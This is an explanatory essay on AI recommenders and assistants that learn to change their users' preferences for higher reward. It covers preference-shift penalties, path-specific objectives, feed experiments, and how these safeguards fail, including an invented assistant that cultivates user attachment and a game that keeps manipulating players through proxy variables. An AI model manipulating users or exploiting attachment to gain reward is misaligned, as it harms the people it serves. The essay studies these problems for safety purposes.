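Google's method of drawing fresh users every day can measure how a new version changes people only after it has changed some of them. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed estimating these changes before release. A company would use its records to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences, compare this with changes it considers safe, and lower the recommender's score by the difference. The recommender could still benefit from changing its users, but only if the gain exceeded the penalty.

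### Inferring preferences from choices

A recommender shows a user a slate, which is a list of items, and the user picks one. Carroll and colleagues describe each item by a list of numbers x, and the user's preferences at time t by a list uₜ of the same length. The item's value to the user, which they call engagement, is

uₜ · x

or the sum of the products of matching numbers. Suppose the two numbers in each list stand for politics and sport. A user with preferences (0.8, 0.6) gets 0.8 from a purely political article, (1, 0), and 0.6 from a purely sporting one, (0, 1).

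The company sees the slates and the choices but never the preferences. To get from one to the other, it needs a choice model, a rule for how people with given preferences choose. Carroll and colleagues use a standard one from economics:

P(user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × e^(β uₜ · x)

The number β measures how consistently people pick what they value more. If the slate holds equal amounts of politics and sport, the user in the example picks politics 55 percent of the time when β is 1 and 88 percent when β is 10.

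Carroll and colleagues assume that the company knows this rule but not how preferences change. A neural network takes a user's past slates and choices and estimates the user's next preferences as a probability distribution. The choice model uses this estimate to predict what the user will pick from the next slate. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the real choices, so it doesn't require observing preferences directly.

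To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the company gives the network a user's history and lets the new recommender produce a slate. The company then draws a simulated choice, adds the slate and the choice to the history, and repeats. Averaging many runs gives the preferences the user would probably have at each later step.

These forecasts start from users' current preferences, which earlier recommenders have already influenced. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to infer a user's initial preferences from their later choices, and a third to simulate how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. The penalty requires this simulation because it compares users' preferences with those they would otherwise have developed.

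### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a good change in preferences. They choose some changes that they trust not to be very harmful, call them "safe shifts", and treat departures from them as a warning. Let uₜ^π be the user's preferences under a policy π, xₜ the item the user picks under that policy, and uₜ^safe the preferences the user would have at that time after a safe shift. The distance between the two courses is

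D = Σₜ E[uₜ^π · xₜ − uₜ^safe · xₜ]

Both terms measure the value of the same items. D is large if users enjoy what the policy gives them much more than they would have with safe preferences.

The simplest baseline is the user's initial preferences, u₀, held constant. Carroll and colleagues call this very crude, since people's preferences change anyway. Their other baseline is meant to capture this natural change. Ideally, it would be how a person's preferences would develop if the person could see all the available content and fully control that development. Nobody can observe this, so Carroll and colleagues instead use the preferences the user would develop with a recommender that picks items at random.

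D ignores any change that doesn't affect the value of the items the user picks, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose the invented weekly assistant gives only plain help, but the user becomes attached to it. The critical user and the won-over user both give plain help a 6, so D is zero even though the user's attitude has changed completely. D measures how much the safe self would disagree about what the system provides, which is only part of how much the person has changed.

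*Constructive Alignment* compares the preferences themselves. If θₜ is the user's preference state and π₀ is the baseline policy, the shift at time t is

d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

where d is some measure of distance. This formula would register the user's attachment. But it takes averages before comparing, which can hide large changes. If θ is a position on a line from left to right, a policy that is equally likely to push a moderate reader to either extreme leaves the average where it was, so the measured shift is zero.

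### The penalized objective

Carroll and colleagues subtract both distances from the engagement that the recommender would otherwise maximize:

Σₜ E[uₜ^π · xₜ] − ν₁ D(initial) − ν₂ D(random)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties. Because each distance contains the engagement term, the objective simplifies. If ν₁ + ν₂ is less than 1, dividing by 1 − ν₁ − ν₂ gives an objective with the same best policy:

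Σₜ E[uₜ^π · xₜ + v₁ u₀ · xₜ + v₂ uₜ^random · xₜ]

where v₁ = ν₁/(1 − ν₁ − ν₂), and likewise for v₂. The penalty therefore works like a weighted vote on every item among the user as they are, the user as they were and the user as they would have been with random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues give the three equal weight in their experiments, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third.

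### Results with simulated users

Because real preferences are hidden, Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. Preferences and items are directions on a circle, divided into 36 steps of 10 degrees. An item is worth 1 to a user if it points the same way as their preferences and −1 if it points the opposite way. The available items cover the circle evenly, and users start with preferences around 130 degrees. Users choose most consistently when their preferences are near 80 degrees, where β (the measure of consistency) reaches 1, or near 270 degrees, where it reaches 4. A recommender can get more engagement from consistent choosers, so it has an incentive to shift users' preferences to 270 degrees.

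The rule for how preferences change comes from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people drift towards preferences that are convenient to have. Each simulated user expects future slates to be full of whatever was most common in the latest one. The user tends to adopt preferences that those slates would satisfy, while still giving weight to their current preferences. So a recommender that fills the feed with one kind of item makes it convenient to like that kind.

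The data for the networks consisted of 10,000 histories of ten steps each, with a quarter held back for checking. Carroll and colleagues first trained recommenders with direct access to the simulated users and their true preferences, so that network errors could not affect the results. The table gives total scores over a run.

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By random-feed preferences | Sum |
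|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender drove nearly all users to one region of the circle, far from where they had started. The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users' preferences much closer to the two baselines.

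The penalized recommenders were trained to maximize the sum in the last column, so their high sums show that the training worked but are not independent evidence that users were better off. The comparison between the two unpenalized recommenders is more informative, since neither was optimizing the sum. The long-horizon one got 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one, but its sum was 35 percent lower. A company that looked only at engagement would have released the long-horizon recommender, which shifted its users' preferences the most.

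Carroll and colleagues say the penalty reduced engagement only slightly, but the long-horizon recommender lost 30 percent, which a company would notice. The result also shows that D can be negative. Under the penalized long-horizon recommender, users got 5.28 from the items they picked, while their initial selves would have got 6.21 from those items, so the recommender was partly serving tastes that its users no longer had.

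### Training in a learned simulator

A real company cannot observe its users' preferences directly and would not want to expose them to a half-trained recommender. Carroll and colleagues therefore also trained recommenders against the learned networks, then tested them on the original simulated users. The penalty still worked despite the networks' errors. The penalized long-horizon recommender reached a sum of 15.52, nearly as high as with direct access to preferences, while the unpenalized one reached 3.36.

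The networks were less reliable for evaluating a finished recommender. They estimated the sum for the unpenalized one at 7.17, more than double its true value. On the random-feed baseline, they estimated its score at 1.48 when the true score was −1.83, so a recommender that should have scored badly looked mildly acceptable. For the penalized recommender, the estimate was 15.15, close to the true value. Carroll and colleagues emphasize that the networks still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. But the errors were largest for the recommender that shifted users' preferences furthest, and they made it look better than it was. This may be because it moved users to parts of the circle where the records contained little data.

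For the unpenalized long-horizon recommender trained with direct access, the networks overestimated the sum by 2.58. Its true sum was only 3.36 lower than that of the unpenalized myopic recommender, so errors of this size could reverse a closer comparison.

The records also suited the random baseline unusually well. In half of them, the recommender showed the full range of items 80 percent of the time, as the random recommender does. Carroll and colleagues did this to represent a company whose past recommenders resembled its safe one. A company that has always personalized its feed would have to predict the effects of random recommendations from records containing hardly any of them.

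### The penalty in the weekly example

Suppose the weekly assistant's objective adds the initial, critical user's scores, multiplied by a weight v, to the scores that the user really gives. Over H weeks, plain help and cultivation earn

6H + 6vH and (9H − 6) + 3vH

Plain help wins if

v > 1 − 2/H

The weight must exceed 0.5 over four weeks and 0.9 over twenty. A weight of 1, as in Carroll and colleagues' experiments, is enough over any number of weeks.

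This depends on how much the scores can rise. Let c again be the points that cultivation costs in the first week and g the points it gains in each later one. The critical user scores cultivation c points below plain help every week, so plain help wins if

v > [g(H − 1) − c] / (cH)

Over a long period, the threshold approaches g/c. This is 1 in the original example, but it rises to 8 if a won-over user gives cultivation a 30 instead of a 9. A weight of 1 would then no longer protect anyone. This can't happen in Carroll and colleagues' simulation, where no item can be worth more than 1 to anybody. A rating scale with a fixed maximum also limits the problem, but hours of use or money spent can grow much further, and a changed user's preferences could then outweigh the original user's.

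A weight that stops the assistant from winning users over may not stop it from exploiting those who are already attached. With a weight of 0.6 over four weeks, the assistant doesn't try to win over a critical user. But if that user becomes attached by accident, another week of cultivation earns 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 10.8, while plain help earns 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 9.6. Only a weight above 1 makes plain help strictly better in both situations.

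### Is a random feed a natural state?

Random recommendations remove the influence of the recommender's choices but not of what is available. If 70 percent of a site's videos are clickbait, a random feed will be about 70 percent clickbait, and the "natural" user is someone who has been watching a lot of it. Anyone who uploads enough material can move the baseline. The simulation avoids this problem because its items cover the circle evenly. Even there, users with a random feed drifted from near 130 degrees towards 80, so their "natural" preferences depended partly on the rule Carroll and colleagues had chosen for how people change.

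On social media, a more familiar alternative is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested what happens when real users switch between this feed and the algorithmic one. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American X users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people. About three quarters of the people who entered the study had been using the algorithmic feed.

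Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction. People who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index combining all the questions on policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations. Party identification and hostility between the parties did not change detectably. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

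Gauthier and colleagues trace part of the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after it was switched off. A long-time user's chronological feed therefore still reflects what the algorithm did earlier. A company that used this feed as its baseline and compared only existing users could conclude that its algorithm had no effect on their politics. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram switched the algorithm off for existing users and found no detectable political effects.

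The asymmetry might have another cause, since people in the two groups had been using different feeds before the experiment and may differ in how easily they change their minds. But if past influence lasts, the baseline has to begin before the user first encountered the system. Carroll and colleagues' counterfactual network is meant to provide this baseline, but it was less accurate than their other networks, and real records may not go back far enough for it to work.

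The experiment on X shows that researchers can measure shifts in real people against a baseline without modeling those people's preferences. It doesn't test a penalty or show that X's algorithm gained anything from the shift in opinions.

### When the choice model is wrong

Carroll and colleagues repeated their preference estimates with a choice model that had the wrong values of β. The estimates were still close to the best possible ones, though larger errors in β made them worse. A wrong choice model also predicted users' choices less well, so a company could test several models and keep the one that predicts choices best.

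This comparison cannot distinguish between explanations that fit the choices equally well. In the choice model, β and the preferences appear only as a product. A user who values an article 2 points more than the alternative when β is 1 picks it 88 percent of the time from an evenly divided slate, and so does a user who values it 1 point more when β is 2. If a new feed doubles β, making people's choices more consistent without making them enjoy anything more, a company that assumes β is unchanged will conclude that their enjoyment has doubled. The simulation mostly avoids this ambiguity by giving all preferences the same length and letting the company know how β varies around the circle.

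The model also doesn't represent users' motives. Alice and Bob, the students Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine clicking on the same articles for different reasons, would appear to have the same preferences. Someone who can't stop scrolling would appear to enjoy it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that what they call preferences only explain behaviour at the moment and don't capture what people want in the long run.

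People who resist a recommender create the opposite error. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) studies how users' strategies can counteract the biases that recommendation algorithms introduce. If someone skips political videos because they fear being drawn in, the choice model will infer that politics bores them. The penalty would then compare their later preferences with initial preferences they never had.

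A company could try to learn the choice model and the preferences together. Carroll and colleagues considered a standard algorithm for this, but it works only if preferences change linearly and the company knows how many hidden quantities make up a user's state. The company could also penalize shifts in behaviour rather than preferences, but then it could not distinguish a person who wants something new from one who is merely seeing something new.

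### Welcome changes and named harms

The penalty also discourages changes that people want. In the weekly example, the numbers are the same for the piano teacher, so a penalty weight of 1 rules out scales as well as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method is conservative, because no list of safe shifts can include every harmless one.

Ashton and Franklin call penalizing the wrong kind of preference shift promising, but they consider the random baseline a poor way to identify such shifts because it ignores what users want their preferences to become. For example, someone who asks a music service to help them learn to enjoy opera doesn't like it yet, and wouldn't like it after listening to a random feed either. Every aria therefore lowers the service's score, because the formula uses those two sets of preferences and ignores the user's request.

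The baseline preferences can also be worse than the ones the system would cause. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that comparing a system's effects with what would happen without intervention is insufficient where people's preferences are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. If a user would have become a compulsive gambler anyway, their baseline self gives gambling advertisements a high score. The penalized objective adds that score to the recommender's reward, which gives the recommender an incentive to show the advertisements.

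A company can avoid choosing a baseline by penalizing a particular harm. Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, show that even this requires a model of how preferences change. Their recommender never suggests harmful items, but a user who rejects its suggestions may find some elsewhere. It maximizes

p(click) − λ p(harm), where p(harm) = (1 − p(click)) × h

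Here λ is the strength of the penalty and h is the probability that a user who looks elsewhere picks something harmful. If preferences are fixed, so is h, and both terms improve when the user is more likely to click. The best policy is then to show whatever the user is most likely to click on, however large λ is.

If people come to like things similar to what they pick, h depends on the recommendations. A run of harmless but violent films might get many clicks while also making the user more likely to look for extreme violence elsewhere. That is a reason to recommend something else, even if it gets fewer clicks. Chee and colleagues prove that alternating between improving the recommendations and updating the user's preferences, an obvious way to look for the best policy, can give arbitrarily poor results. They instead calculate how a small change in the policy would alter the preferences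 that users eventually settle into. In simulations based on the MovieLens film data, with harmful films identified from IMDb's parental guidelines, their policies did up to 77 percent better than the alternatives.

This approach leaves opera lovers alone, but it protects users only from harms that someone has thought to list. Like Carroll and colleagues, Chee and colleagues tested their penalty on simulated users, so neither result shows how well such a penalty would work on real people.

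### A baseline for an assistant that talks

An assistant has no slate to randomize, and it cannot hold a conversation by producing random words. Carroll and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that a policy of doing nothing is hard to define in practice. They add that developers should be more cautious about influence in settings where such a policy is harder to define.

The most obvious baseline is having no assistant, but then everything users learn from the assistant counts as a shift. It is also unclear what users would do without the assistant. A student without an AI tutor might ask a friend, search the web or give up on the subject, and each would change the student differently.

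*Constructive Alignment* suggests that in education, the baseline might be a human tutor. This would handle the piano example well. Ordinary piano teachers assign scales and their pupils come to value them, so an AI teacher that did the same would cause little shift relative to the baseline. An AI teacher that made its pupils dependent on praise would cause a larger shift, provided that human teachers don't usually do this. The developer would need data on how people change under human teachers. Such data is probably easier to get for piano lessons than for companionship, where it is less clear which human relationship to use as the baseline.

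A developer has much better data on earlier versions of its own assistant. But if each release is judged against the one before, small shifts can accumulate. A limit of one point per release allows a shift of ten points over ten releases. Keeping one old version as a permanent baseline prevents this, but it also penalizes improvements in what users have learned to expect. Developers often penalize a model during reinforcement learning for departing too far from the model they started with. This limits changes in the model's replies, but a small change in tone could still have a large effect on a lonely user.

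After choosing a baseline, a developer needs the baseline user's opinion of what the new assistant does. Carroll and colleagues get this from a choice model and a simulator. The developer of an assistant could instead ask people who have used only the baseline version. In the weekly example, adding these users' four-week scores to those of long-term users gives 30 + 12 = 42 for cultivation and 24 + 24 = 48 for plain help. These sums are the values of the penalized objective with a weight of 1.

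These ratings would avoid errors in a simulated user, but the new users would be judging replies written for someone else. They could reasonably judge an answer to a tax question, but would find it much harder to judge a reply that draws on months of shared conversation, because a stranger can't easily tell whether the assistant is being considerate or making the user dependent.

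## Training objectives that ignore effects passing through the user

A penalty on preference shifts fails if changing the user earns more reward than the penalty takes away. In their 2022 paper on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the reward for changing the user. They score each action as though it had no influence on how the user develops. The action may still change the user, but the change no longer affects the score.

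### Delicate and stable parts of the world

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of the world into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. Something is delicate if it is both *subtle*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it, and *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm.

Something can be subtle for several reasons. People may have no acceptable way to rank its possible values, as with political views, or designers may have a ranking in mind that they can't describe accurately. The law may forbid influencing it, as with the market price of an asset. If it is the program that computes the reward, a system that alters the program may escape any penalty for doing so. Some roles also rule out certain aims. For example, a judge should apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

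Leaving readers' tastes out of a recommender's reward function doesn't remove the incentive to change them, because a recommender rewarded only for clicks can still get more clicks by changing what its readers like.

Removing the incentive to influence Z makes the system safe only if Z is also *stable*, meaning that actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to harm it. A puzzle box is manipulable but stable, since it comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling. Similarly, a website that makes programmers type out a command before deleting their work protects the work from accidents but not from an intruder.

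### Scoring an action without its effect on the user

The method uses path-specific effects, which Judea Pearl defined in 2001 to measure how one variable affects another along some causal routes but not others. To score an action a, the designer first chooses a default action ā and a policy π for the system's later actions, normally the policy it currently expects to follow. The designer then predicts how the user would develop after the default action, and calls this course Z_ā. The score is the total reward that would follow from a if the user developed along that course anyway:

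score(a) = E[U with action a, later policy π and user states Z_ā]

Suppose the default for the invented weekly assistant is plain help. A critical user stays critical under that default, so the calculation uses only the scores a critical user would give. Three weeks of cultivation then total 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 instead of 21, while plain help still totals 18. Cultivation would still total 9 even if a won-over user would give it a 30.

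The objective also works in the case where the TI-ignoring design failed. In that case, a won-over user brings easier tasks, and one week of cultivation followed by two weeks of plain help earned 19. The calculation now uses Z_ā wherever the user's state matters, so both the tasks and the standards are those of a critical user, and the same plan earns 3 + 6 + 6 = 15.

The path-specific objective can in principle handle late ratings, which a one-week horizon cannot. It scores the work by what the user would have said about the same work if they had remained critical, but this is difficult to determine.

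### Why the control incentive disappears

In the causal diagram, the user's state at each step depends on their previous state, the system's action and the rest of the world, called the robust state. Farquhar and colleagues delete the arrows into the user's state from the system's actions and from the robust state, starting at the step where the system chooses an action. If they deleted only the arrows from the actions, an action could still affect the user indirectly, for example through a document that the user reads later.

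Their Proposition 1 has two parts. First, the modified diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on the user's state, Z. This follows from the path criterion, because removing those arrows leaves no directed path from the action to Z, and so none through Z to the reward. Second, the path-specific objective equals the ordinary total reward in the modified model, apart from a constant that is the same for every action. A system trained on the path-specific objective therefore behaves as an ordinary system would in a world where it could not affect the user.

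The modified model keeps the arrows out of the user's state, so the system can still adapt to the user. The system has no reason to keep the user as they are, whereas a penalty on shifts in the user's state can reward it for doing so. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention uses the same path criterion, so the result also supports Farquhar and colleagues' description of the trained agent as not intending to use the delicate state, which here is the user's. But the result holds only in the modified model, and in the real world the system's actions still affect the user.

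### An ice cream and a person on the path

In Farquhar and colleagues' first test, an agent has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path gets it there late. A person blocks the short path, and the agent can push them into the river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Earns 1 and ends the task | Earns 1 and ends the task |
| Take the short path | Has no effect | Earns 10 and ends the task |
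| Barge | Earns 0 and puts the person in the river | Has no effect |

An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total of 10. If the objective instead holds the person's position at "on the path", the short path earns nothing even after barging, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1. The lower reward is intended, because the reward function leaves out the harm to the person. If a designer could correctly assign barging a value of −11, the ordinary agent's behaviour would be worth −1 and the path-specific agent's 1.

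A designer could add that penalty here. Farquhar and colleagues chose an easy case to show how the method works, but they intend it for cases where nobody knows what the penalty should be.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested a path-specific agent that took a random action a tenth of the time. It occasionally barged by accident, and then took the short path because the person was already in the river. With barging scored at −11, it averaged 0.9. They say that designers often want an agent to adapt like this. But the objective would also give the agent no reason to help the person out of the river.

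### Three ways to predict the unaffected user

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines for predicting how Z would develop.

| Baseline | Assumption about the user | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Develops as they would under a trusted policy | A simulation of the whole system, including the user |
| State | Develops by a set rule, whatever the system does | Knowledge of how such users usually change |
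| Fixed state | Stays as they are | A record of the user's state, and little expected change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and regard the other two as heuristics. In all three cases, the prediction must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being scored, or the system regains its incentive to change the user. If the designer predicts how the user will develop under the system's own policy and lets that prediction change with the system's actions, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

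A realistic baseline can keep the AI from helping the user improve when the trusted policy would have done so. Suppose an AI piano teacher's baseline is a human teacher who assigns scales, which turn a reluctant beginner into a committed pupil by the following week. The AI's objective is then calculated as if the pupil will be committed from next week on, whatever the AI does now. This week the pupil is still reluctant and rates scales a 3 and favourite tunes a 6, so the AI chooses tunes and plans scales for later. Next week the real pupil is just as reluctant, and the AI makes the same choice again. It never teaches scales, because each week its objective is calculated as if the human teacher's lessons will have made the pupil committed by the next.

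### What experiments cannot measure

Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers generally cannot estimate path-specific scores by trying different actions on different users if the effects last more than one step. The method fails when one variable lies both on a path that the objective should count and on a path that it should ignore.

Suppose half of an assistant's users would confide in it after a week of plain help, and half would after a week of cultivation. Confiding makes a user's next task more personal, which the objective should count, and makes the user fonder of the assistant, which it should ignore. Users give 1 point for help if they are fond of the assistant and the task is personal, or if they are not fond of it and the task is impersonal, and 0 otherwise. In an experiment, everyone who confides becomes fond and brings a personal task, and everyone else does neither,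 so every user gives 1 point.

To score cultivation, the designer must combine the task a user would bring after cultivation with the fondness the same user would have felt after plain help. The task and the fondness always match, giving a score of 1, if the same people confide in both cases, and never match, giving a score of 0, if the people who confide after cultivation are exactly those who would not have confided after plain help. No experiment can distinguish these possibilities, because each user experiences only one version of the week.

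In a simulator, a designer can calculate the scores by rerunning the same user with a different action. With real people, the designer needs further assumptions about how each person would have responded. Farquhar and colleagues note that their approximations remove the control incentive even when the estimated effects are inaccurate, because in all of them the predicted user is unaffected by the action, though a bad estimate can still lead to bad service.

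### Frozen preferences and other special cases

The fixed-state baseline covers an earlier proposal to freeze a model of the user's preferences. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks.

A reader's comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives an example. A site shows visitors up to five links, one at a time, and visitors leave the first time they don't click. They click a link about cats half the time. They click a first link about pandas 40 percent of the time, but anyone who does becomes so keen on pandas that they click every later panda link. Five panda links therefore bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, and five cat links bring about 0.97. If the recommender predicts every click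 from visitors' original opinions, it predicts only about 0.66 clicks for the pandas and shows cats.

This works only if the click predictor hasn't learned the effect of changed opinions from its data. Carey and colleagues suggest training it on people who have each seen only one post, or assuming that one post doesn't affect the response to the next. The same commenter objects that the assumption is false in practice, and that using one post per person would discard most of a company's data.

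Farquhar and colleagues fit several designs for preventing reward tampering into the same framework. Optimizing the current reward function uses a fixed-state baseline, and counterfactual reward functions use a policy baseline. Decoupled approval also uses a policy baseline, but it takes the agent's own policy as the baseline and draws a separate action from it. Jessica Taylor had proposed the general idea of ignoring effects through a chosen channel in 2016, mostly for single decisions.

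Context swapping, which moves learners between copies of an environment, is a restricted policy baseline. It weakens the incentive to change the user but doesn't remove it, because learners eventually return to copies they have already influenced. The copies also drift apart, whereas a proper baseline would start again from the user's actual state at every decision.

### Rerunning the news simulation

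Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, whose readers become more interested in whatever they see. They treated readers' preferences as delicate and their loyalty to the site as robust because, in their view, a site may earn loyalty through good service but shouldn't try to change what readers like.

The recommenders still learned from clicks in the ordinary way, but the outer loop now ranked them by their accuracy on readers with baseline preferences, rather than on the readers they had influenced. The fixed-state version used each reader type's starting preferences, and the policy version used the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. The state version assumed that readers grow slightly fonder of their favourite topic at every step.

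Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions reduced the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy didn't fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Context swapping reduced drift at first by slowing learning, but the recommenders later became more accurate and caused more drift.

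Readers' preferences drifted under every version, and even completely random recommendations caused some drift. Because preferences in this simulation shift even without an incentive to change them, removing that incentive gives only partial protection. The simulation also made the test easier, because it supplied every reader's exact preferences and a way to calculate what they would otherwise have been, neither of which a real site has.

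### A user who is already won over

Under this objective, the weekly assistant has no incentive to win over a critical user, but it treats an attached user much as the agent treats a person already in the river. If the user is already won over when the assistant chooses, they would stay won over even with plain help, because the change is permanent. Cultivation then scores 9 and plain help 6, so the assistant cultivates. It does so whether the attachment came about by accident, through an earlier version of the assistant or through another company's product.

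The problem remains even if attachment is temporary. Suppose attachment lasts as long as the assistant cultivates it but disappears after one week of plain help. The calculation correctly predicts that plain help would make the user critical from next week on. But the user is still attached this week, so cultivation scores 9 and plain help scores 6, and the assistant chooses cultivation. The user stays attached, so the assistant makes the same choice the next week. It can maintain the attachment indefinitely without having an incentive to keep the user attached.

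Freezing the user's state at the first meeting, as the fixed-state version did in the news simulation, would prevent this if the user was critical then, but it would also bring back the drawbacks of initial reward, including reward lock-in.

*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) covers such side effects with a broader concept, the *impact incentive*. This is a tendency to influence a variable, whether the influence helps achieve the objective or is only a side effect of pursuing it. The path-specific objective removes the instrumental control incentive on the user's attachment but can leave an impact incentive. Farquhar and colleagues mention a more worrying possibility, that the content that best fits a user's present worldview might also radicalize them. A recommender could then radicalize many users just by serving their existing tastes.

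### When another variable stands in for the user's opinion

Armstrong and Gorman show how a system can keep manipulating people after its designers have apparently removed the incentive. They consider a mobile game that tries to sell equipment to new players through its choice of their opponents. A player who loses to someone with an expensive weapon may wrongly conclude that the weapon was responsible, and buy one.

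Suppose the game can give the player's opponent either a plain sword or a flashy, expensive one that is no better. The designers score each match by what the player would buy given their original opinion of the weapons. Both matches teach the player the same thing about using swords. The game predicts that, with their original opinion, the player would buy the cheaper sword either way, so showing off the expensive one does not raise the game's score.

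If the flashy sword is replaced with an equally flashy mace, watching a skilled opponent use it makes the player overvalue maces and also teaches them how to fight with one. To score this match, the game must predict what a player would buy after learning to use a mace without coming to overvalue it. Its data include no such player, and they are equally consistent with opinions driving purchases and with skills driving them. If the game has learned that skills drive purchases, restoring the player's original opinion doesn't change its prediction, and it keeps promoting the mace.

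More data may not solve this, because the few players who learn to use the mace without overvaluing it will be unusual. One might be an artist who buys it for its looks, and the game could then treat everybody according to what that artist does.

Carey and colleagues had already warned that removing an incentive on one variable does little if another variable can serve as a proxy for it. In reply to Armstrong and Gorman, researchers who developed the framework agreed that a system can influence a variable without having a control incentive on it. They had renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger goes beyond ordinary side effects, because the system can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the variable. His point seems right for the mace example, since the game chooses that opponent because the match leads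 to a sale, even though it attributes the sale to the wrong cause.

Designers could treat the player's skills as delicate too. But every variable they add to Z removes another legitimate way for the system to do well, and they can't be sure they have found every proxy.

### Losing the incentive to keep a user's trust

Carroll and colleagues group the path-specific objective with natural-shifts reward. They object that the preferences people would have had without the system can themselves favour influence. Two examples are Derek, the would-be poet, and clickbait.

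In the invented clickbait example, a trusting reader scores clickbait 8 and ordinary news 6. If the baseline is ordinary news, the path-specific objective is calculated as if the reader stays trusting, so two days of clickbait earn 16 and two days of news earn 12. The real reader becomes disillusioned after the first day of clickbait and gives lower scores. An ordinary recommender that plans two days ahead and replans every morning avoids clickbait because of those lower scores, but the path-specific objective leaves them out.

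Cutting the path through the user therefore removes a reason to treat people well along with the reason to manipulate them. For many products, fear of losing users' trust is one of the developer's better incentives. A designer could count trust as robust, as Farquhar and colleagues did with readers' loyalty, and leave only other attitudes in Z. Separating them is easier in a simulation, where loyalty and preferences are separate lists of numbers, than in a person, whose trust in an assistant may be part of their attachment to it.

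### What a language model would require

A developer who wanted to apply the method to an assistant would first have to decide which parts of the user are delicate. The developer could not treat the user's whole mind as delicate, because an assistant helps largely by changing what people believe. Suppose a traveller asks when a flight leaves. If the objective is calculated as if the traveller had the beliefs that some default reply would have produced, the assistant's actual answer does not affect whether the traveller catches the flight in that calculation, and a correct time scores no better than a wrong one. The developer would have to let factual beliefs change while holding standards and attachment fixed. A single sentence can affect all of them, which makes Armstrong and Gorman's problem likely to arise. For example, a reward model that can read the conversation might infer the user's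 attachment from their tone and reward it anyway.

The developer would also need judgments from a user whom the assistant had not influenced. A reward model that people have trained in advance resembles a frozen preference model in that nothing the assistant does in later conversations can change it. But annotators judge replies after reading them, so the model has already learned which replies win readers over. Carey and colleagues warned about this contamination in click predictors. The developer might reduce it by having users write down what they want from a reply before they see it, and having a separate model apply those standards. However, users would often leave out something important, and they couldn't list standards for help they didn't know they needed.

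Long conversations add another difficulty, because every message after the first reply comes from a user whom the assistant may have changed. Ordinary chat logs therefore don't show what an unaffected user would have written. The developer would have to simulate that user's messages as well as their ratings, and errors in the simulation could compound over many turns.

A simpler alternative is to train models directly against deception. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) trained models over whole conversations with a reward aimed at deception, and reduced deceptive behaviour by 77.6 percent compared with other instruction-tuned models. This approach still lets a model gain reward by changing the user and targets only one harmful way of doing so. It therefore depends on recognizing deception, and would do little about an assistant that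 won people over without deceiving them.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how conversations with a model changed people's beliefs and behaviour in public policy, finance and health, with participants in the United States, Britain and India. Similar data on how people change while using a trusted assistant could provide the average rates of change that a state baseline needs, but would not show how a particular user would have developed after a different reply.

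## What happens when systems are trained on user feedback

User tampering requires three steps: training changes what the system does, the new behaviour changes the user, and the changed user gives higher reward. Most experiments test only the first step. A chatbot that learns to flatter, for example, may be pleasing people who always liked flattery. In a simulation, researchers can program users to change in response to the system's behaviour and then give higher reward, and see whether the system learns to exploit this.

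### A recommender that learned to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time. Every post comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and the recommender earns one point per click. Its only input is how many posts from each source it has shown the user and how many of those the user has clicked.

Each of the five simulated users has a click probability for each source. The "strong left" user clicks on 40 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of the others. The "moderate left" user clicks on 30 percent of left-wing posts, 25 percent of centrist ones and 10 percent of right-wing ones. Two right-wing users have the mirror-image probabilities, and a centrist user clicks on 40 percent of centrist posts and 20 percent of the others.

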